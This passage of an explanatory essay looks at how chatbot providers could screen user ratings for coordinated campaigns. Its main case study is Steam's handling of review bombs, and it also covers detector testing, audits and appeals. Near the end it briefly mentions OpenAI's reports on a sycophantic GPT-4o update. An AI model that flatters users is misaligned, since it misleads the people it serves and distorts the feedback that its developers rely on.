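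A chatbot provider could let people add "I use a screen reader" to a rating, which would help it find suitable testers without collecting disability data from everyone. Someone running a campaign could add the same label to fake ratings, so the provider should use it to decide what to test, not how much weight to give the rating.

### How Steam handles review bombs

Valve has acted on alarms about user ratings on Steam. Players mark a game as recommended or not recommended, and Steam combines their verdicts into a review score. In 2019, Valve announced that it would remove "off-topic review bombs" from the score. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints the announcement.

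Valve defines a review bomb as a large number of reviews posted in a short period and aimed at lowering a game's score. An automatic tool monitors every game for unusual activity and alerts a team at Valve, but does not determine the cause. The team investigates, and if it finds that the reviews concern something unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game, Steam leaves every review from that period out of the score. The reviews remain readable, Steam discloses the exclusion on the store page, and users can choose to see scores that include them.

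Valve also ran the tool on Steam's entire review history and found many reasons for unusual activity. Off-topic review bombs seemed to be only a small number of them. A provider that automatically excluded every burst would therefore probably discard mostly legitimate feedback.

The team judges whether reviews are relevant, not whether they are authentic. *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026) examined 89 incidents flagged by Steam and found that established, highly engaged users were behind most of the activity. Most of these incidents would therefore not count as campaigns as defined here, and checking account ages would not have exposed them. Steam has separate rules against fake reviews. According to Valve's developer guide, *User Reviews*, people may not use several accounts or accept payment for reviews, and reviews that break the rules no longer count.

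#### Whose concerns count as relevant

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* pointed out that the system depends on how Valve defines "off topic". After what it called long debates, Valve decided to include protests about DRM (software that restricts copying) and about changes to licence agreements. It reasoned that the "general" player cares less about these issues, and that players who do care can still read the reviews.

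That reasoning is dangerous for minority feedback, because the general user of a chatbot doesn't use a screen reader either. Steam would probably still count the complaints in case B, since Valve tells developers who have broken a feature to fix it and wait for the anger to pass. But the team would first have to recognise the fault. Complaints about how an assistant describes a religious minority wouldn't have even that protection.

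Valve's guide also calls criticism of a company's business practices valid feedback. A single review that moderators mark as off-topic still counts towards the score, although fewer people see it. If many people post the same opinion at once, their reviews can stop counting.

#### Honest reviews in an excluded period

Another flaw, according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, is that Steam also drops legitimate reviews from an excluded period. Valve confirmed this, but said that it could not read every review and that the score would remain accurate because review bombs tend to be temporary.

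Excluding a whole period is reasonable for a score that covers years of reviews, but less so for a provider that wants to learn about a fault within days. Excluding the three days in the running example would remove all 900 ratings on forms, including 600 ordinary ones. Steam's opt-out would also be harder for a chatbot provider to offer. Steam can calculate a score with or without the disputed reviews for each visitor, while a chatbot provider would have to train and run a second model.

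A lot of data may be at stake. Ribeiro attributes 11.8 million of Steam's 103 million reviews to the 89 incidents, or about 133,000 per incident. Steam flags periods, and nobody could have checked millions of reviews by hand, so the 11.8 million presumably include many reviews unrelated to the protests.

One advantage of excluding the whole period is that it also removes reviews posted in response to the review bomb. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021) found that an ideologically opposed wave of "anti-bombers" followed the attack on the game *The Last of Us Part II*. About 80% of the game's reviewers had never posted a review before and posted no others in the following months, with no meaningful difference between the two sides. A filter that removed only negative reviews would have left the anti-bombers' reviews in the score. The paper expresses doubt that suppression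 is effective overall and recommends looking at the causes of review bombing.

Human judgement seems hard to replace here. Ribeiro trained a classifier to recognise review incidents that Steam had flagged, using changes in wording, timing and the share of negative reviews. Its F1 was 0.67. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of its alarms would be false and it would miss about a third of the incidents. Even a perfect score would only mean that its output matched the labels from Valve, which runs Steam.

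#### Changes up to 2026

In August 2025, Steam began calculating separate review scores by language, and Kotaku reports that these are now the default. A game qualifies for a score in a language if it has at least 2,000 public reviews, including at least 200 in that language. Valve explained that the overall score had not captured problems that can affect one group of customers, such as a bad translation or poor network connections.

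Separate scores keep a group's complaint visible and limit its effect on everyone else's score. This could work for chatbot feedback when the provider can identify the group, as it can with languages. The 300 ratings in case B would pass a minimum of 200, although only 50 people gave them.

The reviews of *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released in early access in March 2026, show how complaints can overlap. Mein-MMO's *One of the best new games on Steam receives over 10,000 negative* (2026) reported that the game received more than 10,000 negative reviews in one day, mostly from one country. According to UpdateGamers, the wave in April was a response to an unpopular update. In May, another wave of reviewers objected to the media critic Anita Sarkeesian, whom the credits listed as a consultant, and Steam displayed a notice about off-topic activity.

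*Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026) counted 51,859 reviews in 30 days, 65% of them negative, and attributed the low score to both controversies. If Valve excludes reviews from the days of the second wave, it also excludes any complaints about the update posted on those days.

Other critics think Steam does too little. PCGamesN's *Highguard's rocky release proves that Steam reviews aren't fit for purpose* describes a free game that received many bad reviews within minutes of its launch, before anyone could have played it properly. Among people who had played for more than five hours on the first day, 78% of reviews were positive. The comparison makes the early reviews look unreliable, but it is biased in the game's favor, since people who dislike a game rarely play it for five hours. A chatbot provider that trusted only its heaviest users would have the same bias, and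 in case B, the first people it ignored would be those who could no longer use the assistant.

### Measuring whether the system works

A provider can test its detector by having a team that didn't build it plant campaigns using test accounts and try to avoid detection. The provider would keep the test accounts' ratings out of training. Ten such tests give only a rough estimate of the detector's success rate against campaigns of this kind. If it catches eight, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

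Testing the system with honest groups is just as important. The provider could ask 50 people who use screen readers to try a version with a known fault and report what they find. The system passes if their complaint isn't filtered out and reaches someone who can fix the fault.

Error rates for each user group are harder to establish. If the detector flags none of 50 honest screen-reader users, its false positive rate for the group could still be about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such users and no false flags. Providers therefore have the most trouble proving that errors are rare for small groups, which are also the most exposed to errors.

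Audits of excluded data can detect some of those errors. Reviewers should receive a random sample of excluded ratings mixed with accepted ones, without knowing which are which. If they judge 60 of 200 excluded ratings to be honest, an estimated 30% of all excluded ratings are honest, give or take six percentage points. But if only 1% of the excluded ratings come from screen-reader users, the sample will contain about two of their ratings, too few to estimate an error rate for that group. The provider should therefore draw extra ratings from small topics and from tight groups of accounts.

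Appeals work only if people know that the provider has discarded their ratings. But notifying each user would also reveal to an operator which fake accounts the detector had found. Steam avoids this by disclosing the excluded period on the store page. A chatbot provider could announce that it had set aside three days of ratings on the topic of forms. Anyone who had rated that topic could then object, and the provider would not have identified the suspected accounts.

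The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes a provider makes. If 2% of 200 wrongly flagged users appeal, the provider hears from only four. Persistence can also matter more than the merits of a case. According to HotHardware, the game developer Natalie Lawhead reported an antisemitic review of her work. Steam's moderators first cleared the review, then removed it after other people had reported it. Steam removed a second hostile review only after she spoke directly to a Valve employee.

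### What AI developers have disclosed

The developers' publications discussed so far cover how companies use feedback more than how they screen it for campaigns. Meta's reliance on trained annotators and Cursor's regression tests limit the damage a campaign can do, but neither requires the company to identify one. OpenAI's reports on the sycophantic GPT-4o update don't mention coordinated accounts.

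Anthropic uses links between accounts to find people copying its models. It could use the same links to investigate ratings, but its disclosure about copying doesn't show whether it does. Chatbot Arena has gone further by publishing its statistical test for anomalous voters.

Companies have a good reason to keep their exact thresholds secret, since an operator who knew them could stay just below them. But companies could publish the share of feedback they exclude, how often audits find that an exclusion was wrong, and whether users can appeal. This would give an operator little help and let outsiders judge how a company treats honest complaints.
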